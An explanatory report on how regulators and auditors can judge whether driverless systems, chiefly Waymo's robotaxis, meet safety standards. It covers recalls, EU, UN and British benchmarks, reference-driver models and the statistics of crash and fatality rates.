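# Auditing AI systems that replace human operators in safety-critical transport decisions

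## What is an audit of an AI system that has replaced a human operator?

A performance audit of an AI system in transport is a structured examination of whether the system, once in service, meets its safety standard, and whether the evidence for that is trustworthy. It takes place at set intervals or after a trigger such as a serious incident. Aviation authorities have long audited airlines, and railway regulators have long audited train companies. But software now makes some of the decisions that drivers, train operators and controllers used to make, and most ways of checking on those people assume that the operator has a licence, a body and a memory.

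### The decisions that change hands

A driver who meets a line of cones on a freeway has to judge whether a gap between them is a way through. On 18 May 2026, software steered seven robotaxis between such cones and into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robotaxis belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, which described the episode to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

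On Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which has run without drivers since it opened in 1998, software closes the doors at each stop, confirms that they have locked and starts the train. On an older line, a driver looks along the platform before doing this. Metro software of this kind mostly follows fixed rules that engineers wrote in advance, so an auditor can read them. A robotaxi relies heavily on models that learned from data, so reading its code doesn't show how it will drive.

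Air traffic control is at an earlier stage. One controller or a small team manages each block of airspace, called a sector. When two airliners converge at the same altitude, the controller chooses which one to turn or climb, and how soon. Software can already predict the conflict and propose a solution, but it replaces the controller in this decision only when it issues the instruction without waiting for the controller to agree. In ordinary airline traffic, the controller still normally gives the instruction.

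In road vehicles, the system that replaces the human operator is called an automated driving system (ADS). It consists of the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, without a human driver, under stated conditions. These conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD) and cover the places, roads, weather and times for which the makers designed the system. An ODD can include a type of road in some places and exclude it in others. Until mid-November 2026, Waymo's cars used freeways in only five of the company's 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). An ODD can also shrink quickly. After a recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps on every affected vehicle by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall. If an ADS cannot continue safely,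 it should bring the vehicle to a stable, stopped state, called a minimal risk condition.

### The scale in late 2026

Most of the public evidence comes from driverless cars, mainly Waymo's. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The forecasting firm FutureSearch estimates that it was driving about 6 million miles a week by 24 November, up from about 2 million thirteen months earlier (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, a monthly record, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). It was operating in 15 US cities by late October (Hong, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). Its fleet had 4,488 vehicles in November, if Rivers (2026) is right in *Waymo Issues Two Important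 Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the latest recalls cover the whole fleet.

An average American driver covers roughly 13,000 miles a year. A single company's software drives six million miles a week, as much as about 24,000 of those drivers.

### How authorities supervise human operators

Each of the tools for supervising people addresses a human weakness. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper from the US Department of Transportation, sorts the hazards of human operation into diminished skill (from fatigue, alcohol, distraction or workload), lost ability (such as failing sight), and harmful intent.

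A licence shows that the holder once had the skill. Medical checks detect lost ability, and limits on working hours reduce fatigue. US federal rules let a truck driver carrying goods drive for at most 11 hours after 10 hours off duty, and require a new medical certificate at least every two years. Periodic re-examination detects skills that have faded. Airline pilots return to the simulator at set intervals, and air traffic controllers must keep proving their competence for the unit where they work. Private motorists face the lightest checks, since most never take a second road test. Discipline, from penalty points to dismissal, addresses deliberate misconduct and carelessness, and influences colleagues who hear about it as well as the offender.

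A driving test samples well under an hour of someone's driving, and the examiner infers from it how they will drive in other situations. This inference assumes that people bring general understanding to the task, which examiners rarely need to state. Someone who handles junctions and pedestrians competently will almost certainly also cope with a police officer who waves traffic through a red light.

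### What fails when the operator is software

A short test reveals much less about software than about a person, however well the software does on it. One of Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 concerned police directing traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most human drivers would remember that the officer was still there. Yu and colleagues describe a general pattern in which automated systems may beat people at well-defined tasks but recover less well from unexpected circumstances.

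Software does not tire, so it needs no limits on working hours. The equivalent of a human operator's medical check is an inspection of the cameras, lidar units (which measure distance with laser light) and computers, which get dirty, drift out of alignment or break.

Taking a dangerous human driver off the road removes the danger, but this kind of discipline fails with robotaxis because one software version controls the whole fleet. Removing one car achieves almost nothing when the rest would do the same thing in the same place. Waymo's recall report of July 2026 covers 3,871 vehicles and estimates that 100% of them have the defect. The errors also occur in clusters. Five cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April, and seven drove between the cones in the Bay Area on 18 May. If seven human drivers had done that on one day, investigators would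 have suspected that the cones were badly placed. An auditor can therefore see an excellent average record for a fleet in which every car has the same fault, because the fault appears only in a particular situation. An advantage of shared software is that one correction also reaches every vehicle.

Of the methods used to check human operators, periodic re-examination carries over best to AI systems, but its timing cannot depend on the calendar alone. A person's driving changes slowly, whereas Waymo installed new software on every vehicle capable of driverless operation between 16 and 29 June. The update changed how the cars recognised construction zones, how they ranked them against other hazards, and how fast they drove when they detected a possible one. By the end of June, an examination from May would have described software that was no longer in use. A newer version is also not necessarily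 better in every situation. One fault described in the July report was that the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, so a behaviour meant to protect people helped to send cars into roadworks.

Rivers found in the recall documents that, after the update, there were eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that the company had paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Such a ban is roughly the software equivalent of suspending a licence, with the authority removing part of the ODD for every vehicle at once.

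Software also cannot testify. After a crash, police ask the driver what they saw and why they acted as they did, and can check the answers against other witnesses' accounts. A robotaxi leaves sensor data and logs, which its maker's engineers usually interpret first. Their interpretation may be imprecise. The July report attributes the Bay Area entries to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone, which leaves unclear whether the cars perceived the roadworks and drove in anyway or never perceived them.

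Existing law has one set of rules for human operators and another for the vehicles they operate. The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, concludes in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that neither set fits a vehicle that drives itself. Licensing offices have only examined people, and vehicle inspectors have never had to assess how a car makes decisions.

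### Audit, approval, monitoring and investigation

Three other activities also produce evidence about safety, and each of them would have seen the closed-lane problem differently.

Type approval is an authority's decision, before sale or use, that a vehicle design meets the rules. Europe and Japan rely on it, while US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Type approval can find a missing function or a design that fails a set test, but the ITF warns that manufacturers may tune their systems to scenarios they know in advance. It also comes too early to catch problems that a particular road layout will cause, or problems in later software, unless the rules require updates to be reviewed again.

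In-service monitoring and reporting means collecting data after deployment and sending the required parts to the authority. Its advantage is speed. Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group, began reviewing the Phoenix events the day after five of them happened. The weakness of in-service monitoring is that the operator usually decides what counts as an event, so the statistics omit any kind of event that nobody defined. NHTSA opened its inquiry into how Waymo cars behave around stopped school buses because of a media report, then inferred from the fleet's mileage that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

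An accident investigation reconstructs one event in depth. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, are each examining how a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. An investigation can establish a cause better than statistics can, but it cannot show how often that cause operates, and it generally begins only after harm has occurred. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events that led to its November recall, so an investigator who waits for a crash would not have examined them.

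A performance audit examines the whole record over a period and tests the operator's claims about it. An auditor in September 2026 could have asked whether the June update worked, how many closed lanes the cars had encountered since, whether the company's search of its logs had found every wrongful entry, and what evidence had persuaded managers to reopen the freeways. An audit like this can reveal a slow decline, an undercount, or a repair that the company approved too early. It cannot catch an event as it happens or prove that a rare fault is absent, and it can do little about anything that was not recorded. The public filings are not enough to determine whether an audit would have caught this problem before October, since they give the number of wrongful entries but not the number of closures that the cars handled correctly.

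That missing number is the exposure, which is the amount of operation, in miles, hours or encounters, during which an event could have happened. The ITF asks authorities to collect it alongside every set of incident data. The choice of unit matters because, by Hubbard's account, nearly half of the miles that Waymo drives carry no passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, but it endangers pedestrians as much as a full one does.

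Auditors combine exposure, such as miles driven, with lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators count harm that has happened. Waymo's published rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for its human benchmark. Leading indicators count events that people think precede harm, such as near misses or entries into closed lanes. The two kinds of indicator can conflict even when both are correct. California's regulator called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" while the company's crash figures stayed far better than the human ones. Those figures use a benchmark that covers only surface streets, so they had little bearing on freeway safety.

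An auditor also examines the operator's safety case and safety management system (SMS). The safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The SMS is the organisation's set of processes for finding, controlling and reviewing safety risks. Waymo's committee meetings of April and May were part of its SMS. A sound audit checks the safety case against the road record, and the SMS against what staff actually did.

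### The people who remain

A driverless fleet still employs people whose mistakes can hurt someone. Yu and colleagues point out that humans can both cause and prevent accidents even in the most automated systems, and that a risk assessment that omits them is incomplete.

Remote assistants give a car information or confirm its plan from a distance while the system keeps driving. Waymo's June remedy included new software and made more remote assistance available when a car enters a freeway construction zone. The fleet's performance around roadworks depends partly on how quickly and how well these people answer. An audit of the software alone would attribute the assistants' successes and errors to the software. The methods already used to oversee human operators, including training, limits on hours and re-examination, still suit remote assistants. An auditor will also want to know how many cars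 each assistant handles at once.

Fleet supervisors decide where and when the cars may run. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, four days before the last vehicles had received the corrected software. It is unclear from the filing whether any car returned to a freeway without it, but an auditor could find out from the dispatch records. Maintenance staff clean, align and replace the sensors and make sure that each vehicle runs the correct software version. A misaligned camera can make one car behave worse than the rest of the fleet, a fault that fleet-wide averages easily hide.

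### From standard to liability

The parts of an audit depend on one another, as the example of closed lanes shows. An audit first needs a standard, which may come from a regulation such as UN Regulation No. 185 or from the operator's own safety case. For roadworks, the standard might be that a car enters closed lanes no more often than a careful human driver does. Measuring this requires a metric, such as entries per thousand closures met, and records of every closure, including those where nothing went wrong. The auditor tests those records, for instance by taking a highway agency's list of closures and looking up what the cars did at each one. The auditor then reports a finding on whether the system met the standard, and how certain that finding is. Correction follows through new software, a smaller operational design domain (ODD) or changed staffing, and somebody has to check that it worked.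 Liability comes last, when courts and insurers ask what the operator knew and when.

A flaw in an early step of an audit undermines the later steps. If nobody has decided how many wrongful entries are too many, an auditor can count all eleven autumn incidents correctly and still be unable to say whether the system failed.

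## How well must the system perform to pass?

An auditor should set the pass mark before seeing the results, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can usually find a comparison that makes the system pass or fail. In an invented example, sober, alert drivers have 2 crashes per million miles, impaired drivers have 22, and impaired drivers account for 5% of the miles, so the average is 3. A robotaxi fleet with 2.7 crashes per million miles has a crash rate 10% lower than the average driver's and 35% higher than a sober, alert driver's.

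The main legal texts of 2026 differ over which standard of human driving an automated vehicle should be compared with. EU law uses human-driven vehicles as they are, while the UN's new regulation and Britain's draft principles use a competent and careful driver.

### No more risk than a human-driven vehicle

EU type approval requires that a fully automated vehicle be free of "unreasonable risk". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines this as an "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users that is higher than for a manually driven vehicle that provides "comparable transportation services" in similar situations. The comparison covers only driving inside the operational design domain (ODD). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended several other definitions in March but did not change this one.

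The wording doesn't restrict who is driving the manual vehicle, so on a plain reading the comparison includes drunk and tired drivers. The phrase "comparable transportation services" narrows the comparison a little. A driverless shuttle has to match buses, and a robotaxi presumably has to match taxis, whose drivers may be better or worse than private motorists.

The manufacturer must turn this definition into numerical acceptance criteria that take account of accident data, the state of the art and the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles", so the EU rules also refer to careful drivers. A footnote suggests one death per ten million hours of operation, and allows other measures if the manufacturer can justify them. At an average of 25 mph, ten million hours is 250 million miles, slightly less than Waymo's total driverless mileage up to June 2026. The number of deaths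 in a single fleet would therefore be little evidence of whether it met the figure. A fixed rate per hour would also allow a shuttle that averages 10 mph to cause six times as many deaths per mile as a car that averages 60 mph.

The ordinary driver is a sensible benchmark in one respect, because the software replaces ordinary drivers. If it crashes less often than they did on the same trips, fewer people get hurt. Researchers can also estimate ordinary drivers' crash rate from real records, though with difficulties that the next section covers.

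But an audit that used only the human benchmark would miss a severe decline in a system that is much safer than human drivers. On Waymo's published injury figures, its cars could become five times as dangerous and still beat the benchmark. The invented fleet above also passes, even though a sober driver who switches from her own car to one of its robotaxis becomes more likely to be in a crash.

### The competent and careful driver

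UN Regulation No. 185, on the approval of vehicles with an ADS, requires the system to be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, adopted the text on 24 June 2026. The regulation is not yet binding in December 2026. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July still described it as a draft, and it takes effect six months after that notice, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that it was expected to enter into force in about a month.

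On the same day, the forum adopted a companion Global Technical Regulation (*UN automated driving regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Shoosmiths). It applies the same performance standard but falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States. Members may write the regulation into domestic law (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). NHTSA (2026) asked for public comment on the draft to help shape the US position, including any later domestic action.

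Regulation No. 185 treats the careful driver as a "general concept" and sets no crash rate for it. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules depend more on the SMS, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the careful-driver level. It could model a reference driver, assess behaviour, or combine the two, and no approach is presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement with different pass marks, so an auditor has to find out from each safety case which mark the manufacturer chose and when it chose it.

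Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for British roads to be safer with them than without them. The Department for Transport published a draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September. Salisbury (2026) still described it as a draft in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* on 27 November, two days after a debate among MPs.

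In 2022 the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies, gave ministers three candidate standards. A vehicle could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who answered the Commissions' consultation wanted more safety than human drivers in general provide, but they disagreed beyond that. The draft adopts the competent and careful driver as a minimum. The department reasons that a careful driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or skilled but careless. It rejected anything higher partly because nobody could define it. Respondents who described driving that was better than competent and careful mostly listed the behaviours of a competent and careful driver.

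The draft contains ten principles but no numerical target. The principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and staying within the system's design limits. The department considered a target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and gave several reasons against it. Early British fleets will be too small to produce significant results, some police forces' collision data are unreliable, and crash figures don't exist yet when the minister decides whether to authorise a vehicle.

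These are good reasons for not setting a numerical standard at authorisation. They are weaker for the annual assessment of the whole fleet that the same Act requires, because by then the fleet has a road record that grows each year. The department also expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be, as a group, as safe as careful drivers. An audit should test that prediction, which a list of behaviours cannot do by itself.

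In a companion document, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department summarised 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Some respondents thought that comparison with human drivers, especially average ones, would entrench a low standard, when the public expects automated vehicles to be as closely controlled as trains and aircraft (which have numerical targets). Others doubted that anyone could collect enough data for the comparison before deployment, and proposed judging the quality of the engineering first and comparing crash rates later. That order suits periodic audits, provided that somebody writes down the crash-rate threshold at the start.

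### How to measure a driver whom nobody has observed

Nobody knows the careful driver's crash rate. Police reports may show which drivers in crashes were drunk, but no agency records how many miles sober, attentive people drive without crashing. In the invented example, the 5% share of miles driven impaired was an assumption. A real auditor would have to guess that share, and the careful driver's calculated crash rate would depend on the guess.

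Reference-driver models avoid the problem by working on one conflict at a time. An engineer reconstructs a dangerous moment from sensor logs or a crash report and replaces the vehicle's actual response with that of a simulated driver. The model specifies when this driver notices the danger, how long the foot takes to reach the brake and how hard the car then slows. If the simulated driver avoids the crash and the automated system did not, the system falls below the standard in that situation. Repeating this over many conflicts gives a score.

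UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains a well-known model of a careful human driver. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, or 1.15 seconds in all. The EU regulation assumes that an approaching driver needs longer to react, 1.5 seconds, and uses that figure to decide how much room an automated vehicle must leave when it turns across traffic.

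A difference of 0.35 seconds in reaction time can decide whether the system passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 45 metres ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h, and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. A model driver who reacts in 1.15 seconds covers 19 metres before braking and 23 metres while braking, and stops about 3 metres short. One who reacts in 1.5 seconds covers 25 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. An automated car that had the same collision would fail if compared with the faster driver and pass if compared with the slower one. Both reaction times come from official rules, though neither was meant for this situation.

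Software usually reacts faster than a human driver. For cars that cut in, the EU regulation assumes that an automated vehicle starts emergency braking within 0.1 seconds. But careful driving consists largely of earlier actions, such as slowing beside a row of parked cars before any child appears. If a model starts at the moment of conflict, it starts at the speed the software had already chosen, so the comparison can miss that the software arrived too fast. Reaction time also doesn't measure failures to keep track of someone hidden from view, as in Waymo's recall over manual traffic control.

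Behaviour-based methods are meant to cover this earlier part of driving. According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering defining a careful driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. British driving-test and vehicle-approval officials have adapted the framework that examiners use to assess people. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes a way to turn such judgements into numbers. Experts ride with human drivers and record their opinion of the driving, and researchers then look for the range of distances and speeds that the experts accept. So far, the method has a proof of concept for one task, keeping a distance from the car ahead on a highway. Op den Camp and de Gelder expect that the work would have to expand significantly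 to cover the full variety of situations, countries and driving cultures in Europe.

For now, the careful-driver standard is more useful for judging particular incidents than for setting a fleet's permitted crash rate. An auditor who uses a model of such a driver should set its reaction times and braking limits beforehand and report whether changing them would change the verdict.

### Is one overall rate enough?

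A benchmark based on total injuries can also hide changes in who gets hurt. Suppose that, per unit of travel, human-driven vehicles injure 8 occupants and 2 pedestrians, while automated vehicles injure 1 occupant and 4 pedestrians. Pedestrian injuries double even though total injuries fall from 10 to 5.

This system passes under the EU definition because that refers to the overall level of risk. Another clause in the regulation forbids prioritising the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside. But that clause is among the rules for emergencies, and injuries to pedestrians could double without any such preference, for instance because the cameras are slow to recognise people at night. Under UN Regulation No. 185, the answer depends on how the manufacturer has defined its careful driver. The system comes closest to failing under the British draft. The department writes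 that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group, but the principle rules out only a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft leaves open whether a doubling is disproportionate when the total has halved.

Supporters of a single overall threshold can point to the five people who no longer get hurt. If the auditor fails the system and human drivers return, so will those injuries. Pedestrians may object that they bear the added risk while passengers get the benefit, and that they never agreed to this. The usual reply is that most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, so almost everyone gains over a lifetime. This reply is weak for children and people who cannot afford to ride.

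An overall threshold can still take account of severity. A pedestrian's injury is often worse than a car occupant's, so an auditor might give it a weight, *w*. Human driving then scores 8 + 2*w* and the automated system 1 + 4*w*, so the system does worse than human drivers if a typical pedestrian injury counts as more than 3.5 times as bad as an occupant's. Somebody has to choose that weight openly, before the audit. The total also depends on how often the cars are empty. If a fleet often drives without passengers, as Waymo's does, part of the fall from 8 injured occupants to 1 could come from empty seats rather than better driving.

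Separate thresholds for pedestrians, cyclists and occupants, or for situations such as freeways and school zones, would expose the problem directly. They would also help reveal faults like Waymo's entries into closed lanes, which an excellent average concealed. However, each division leaves less data in each group. With 20 independent groups and a 5% chance of a false failure in each, an acceptable system would also fail in at least one group 64% of the time. An auditor can limit false failures by naming a few groups in advance and allowing each a stated margin.

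A strict limit for pedestrians also raises a moral objection, because it could keep a system off the road that would have spared five people. But the auditor can approve the system for some conditions and not others. If the extra injuries happen on unlit streets, the operator can remove those streets from the ODD at night until it has corrected the fault, and keep most of the benefit. Separate thresholds are worth the added statistical difficulty because a failure in one group shows where to act. They work best alongside an overall limit, since a system could stay within every group's margin and still injure more people in total.

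### Traffic rules as the pass mark

Another approach is to require the system to obey traffic law and to count every breach. The EU regulation requires compliance with the rules of the country where the system operates, and the first British principle covers both traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users. Auditors can apply this standard without estimating how humans drive, and it can reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt, such as when a car illegally passes a stopped school bus while no child is crossing.

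Good drivers sometimes break traffic rules for safety. They cross a solid line to get around a fallen cyclist, or move into a junction on red to let an ambulance through. A system that never did so might block the road or create a new danger. Supporters of strict compliance can answer that the law already contains some exceptions, such as a police officer's signal overriding a traffic light, and that operators can propose others for the authority to accept in advance. The auditor would then treat any breach outside these exceptions as a finding, and would not have to accept an excuse the company's engineers devised afterwards.

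The standard must cover more than compliance with traffic rules, because a car can obey every rule and still hit a pedestrian whom a careful driver would have avoided. In the hypothetical case above, all four injured pedestrians might have stepped into the road unlawfully. Crash thresholds are needed to cover such cases, while compliance checks catch violations that have not yet caused harm. If the authority had set a limit of zero unauthorised entries into closed freeway lanes, Waymo would have exceeded it with the first of its eleven entries that autumn.

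## What can crash rates show, and after how much driving?

An auditor who has set a crash threshold still has to allow for chance. If two fleets with identical software drive the same distance, one can have three crashes and the other nine. The auditor needs to know how far a fleet's recorded crash rate could differ from its true rate by chance, and how many miles it takes to narrow that range. A large robotaxi fleet now produces good evidence about injuries within weeks or months, but good evidence about deaths takes years.

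### Chance and the Poisson model

Suppose that a fleet has *λ* crashes per million miles in the long run and drives *n* million miles. On average it will have *λn* crashes, but the actual number varies. The usual model of this variation is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly *x* crashes:

P(*x*) = e^(−*λn*) × (*λn*)^*x* / *x*!

Here e is about 2.718, and *x*! means 1 × 2 × … × *x*. A fleet that averages two crashes over a given distance will have none about 14% of the time and five or more about 5% of the time.

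The estimated crash rate is *x*/*n*. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. A Poisson count typically differs from its average by about its own square root, which here is 8. Going 1.96 times that far in each direction gives a range of 48 to 80 crashes, or 0.97 to 1.60 per million miles. This is a 95% confidence interval, meaning that the method produces a range containing the true rate 95% of the time. The approximation works for counts above about 30, and smaller counts need an exact calculation. Halving the interval's relative width takes four times as many crashes.

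*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the model's three assumptions for road testing: two events never happen at the same instant, the expected number of events grows in proportion to distance, and one event does not make another more likely. Shared software makes the third assumption less plausible. When seven Waymo cars drove between the same kind of cones on one day, the result was closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. If events always came in batches of seven, the true uncertainty range would be about 2.6 times (the square root of seven) as wide as the formula suggests.

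### What a record without deaths can prove

If a fleet has had no events at all, the estimated rate is zero, which nobody should believe. The auditor can still calculate an upper limit. With *x* = 0, the Poisson formula reduces to e^(−*λn*), the chance of a clean record. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for the rate gives

*λ* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Any higher rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper limit.

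*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the US research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. It found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. Waymo would take over two and a half years to drive that far at the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported in October 2025, or 46 weeks at its present pace of about six million.

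Waymo must have passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but the mileage alone proves nothing about deaths. The 275-million-mile threshold applies only if nobody has died in any crash involving the cars, whoever caused it. A test that permits one death needs 435 million miles, and one that permits two needs 578 million. The auditor has to choose the number of permitted deaths beforehand. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small.

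A record of no fatal crashes over a shorter distance can be weak evidence of safety. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles Waymo drove up to the end of 2024. On their figures, human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, would have averaged 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, with about a one-in-three chance of having none.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to prove that it is safer than human drivers. The answer depends on statistical power, the probability that a test detects an improvement that really exists. If a fleet has 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, a test over 5 billion miles has only 50% power, and 80% power requires more than 11 billion miles. A fleet driving six million miles a week would take 36 years to cover that longer distance.

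These figures, which gave rise to the common belief that driving can never prove safety, depend on the assumed 20%. If a fleet had 80% fewer deaths, the 578-million-mile test that permits two deaths would have about 87% power. Fleets have also grown. RAND's imagined fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would cover 22 million miles a year. Waymo now drives that far in about four weeks. The argument is older than RAND's report. Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, that the report ignores two predecessors from aerospace, published almost 25 years earlier.

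### Injuries and minor crashes

More frequent events give answers much sooner, as Kalra and Paddock's results show.

| Outcome | US rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed to show a rate no higher | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

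At its present pace, Waymo drives 161 million miles in about six months. However, the most common collisions reveal the least about serious harm. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reports to the federal government, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. An auditor who counted all reported collisions would quickly get a precise result, but it would mostly reflect minor damage.

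### What the studies of Waymo have found

Waymo compares its 271.3 million driverless miles with human driving on surface streets in five areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
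|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The most striking reduction is based on three crashes. Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown until the police report arrives, and counts it as serious only if the report confirms it, so a few late reports could noticeably change that figure. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 169.

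The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo researchers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. Outsiders can check the arithmetic by downloading the crash lists and mileage and repeating the calculation, but they still have to rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

Teoh and colleagues came closest to an independent replication. They took federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, and removed those that were not on public roads, were not crashes or did not involve a vehicle under automated control. They then read the remaining 736 accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Driverless Waymo cars crashed at 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), and their injury crash rate was 0.19 times the human rate (0.11 to 0.32).

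The study is a preprint that IIHS paid for. The researchers had no stake in Waymo's results, but they had to rely on Waymo's published mileage. The results for individual cities and crash types are much less certain. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. For crashes with cyclists, the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate was 1.19, but with only three crashes the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, which is compatible with a rate far below the human one or nearly four times as high.

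Insurance claims provide different evidence, because they concern harm for which someone holds the operator liable. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare third-party claims against its robotaxis with those against human drivers from the same postal areas. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims. By the rule above, zero claims over that distance is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.79 per million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a second study, over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. The reductions were 86% and 90% against recent car models with modern driver assistance, so newer cars explain little of the difference. But claims omit crashes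 for which nobody blames the robotaxi, and these studies are not independent either, because Waymo was involved in them.

The three kinds of study share some data but have different weaknesses, and all of them favour Waymo by a wide margin. An auditor can reasonably accept that its cars have had far fewer injury crashes on surface streets than local human drivers. The size of the reduction is less certain, because it depends on how researchers calculate the human crash rate.

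### How the benchmark changes the answer

Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Under-reporting explains part of the gap. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo multiplies the police figures by about 1.47. This correction accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two studies in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it raises 1.27 only to 1.87. Most of the remaining gap is probably geographical. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars drive.

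Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, because any driver would crash more often on crowded streets. It also involves more modelling, which an auditor has to check. More driving would not resolve a dispute like this, because extra miles reduce the effect of chance but don't correct a badly chosen benchmark.

A national average would be a worse benchmark. RAND's national figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles includes freeways and rural roads, leaves out unreported injuries, and counts injured people, while Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes. Compared with that figure, which is 0.77 per million miles, Waymo's 0.67 would look like an improvement of only 13%. A benchmark that counts crashes causes a similar error when the fleet's figure counts vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes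 involve more than one vehicle.

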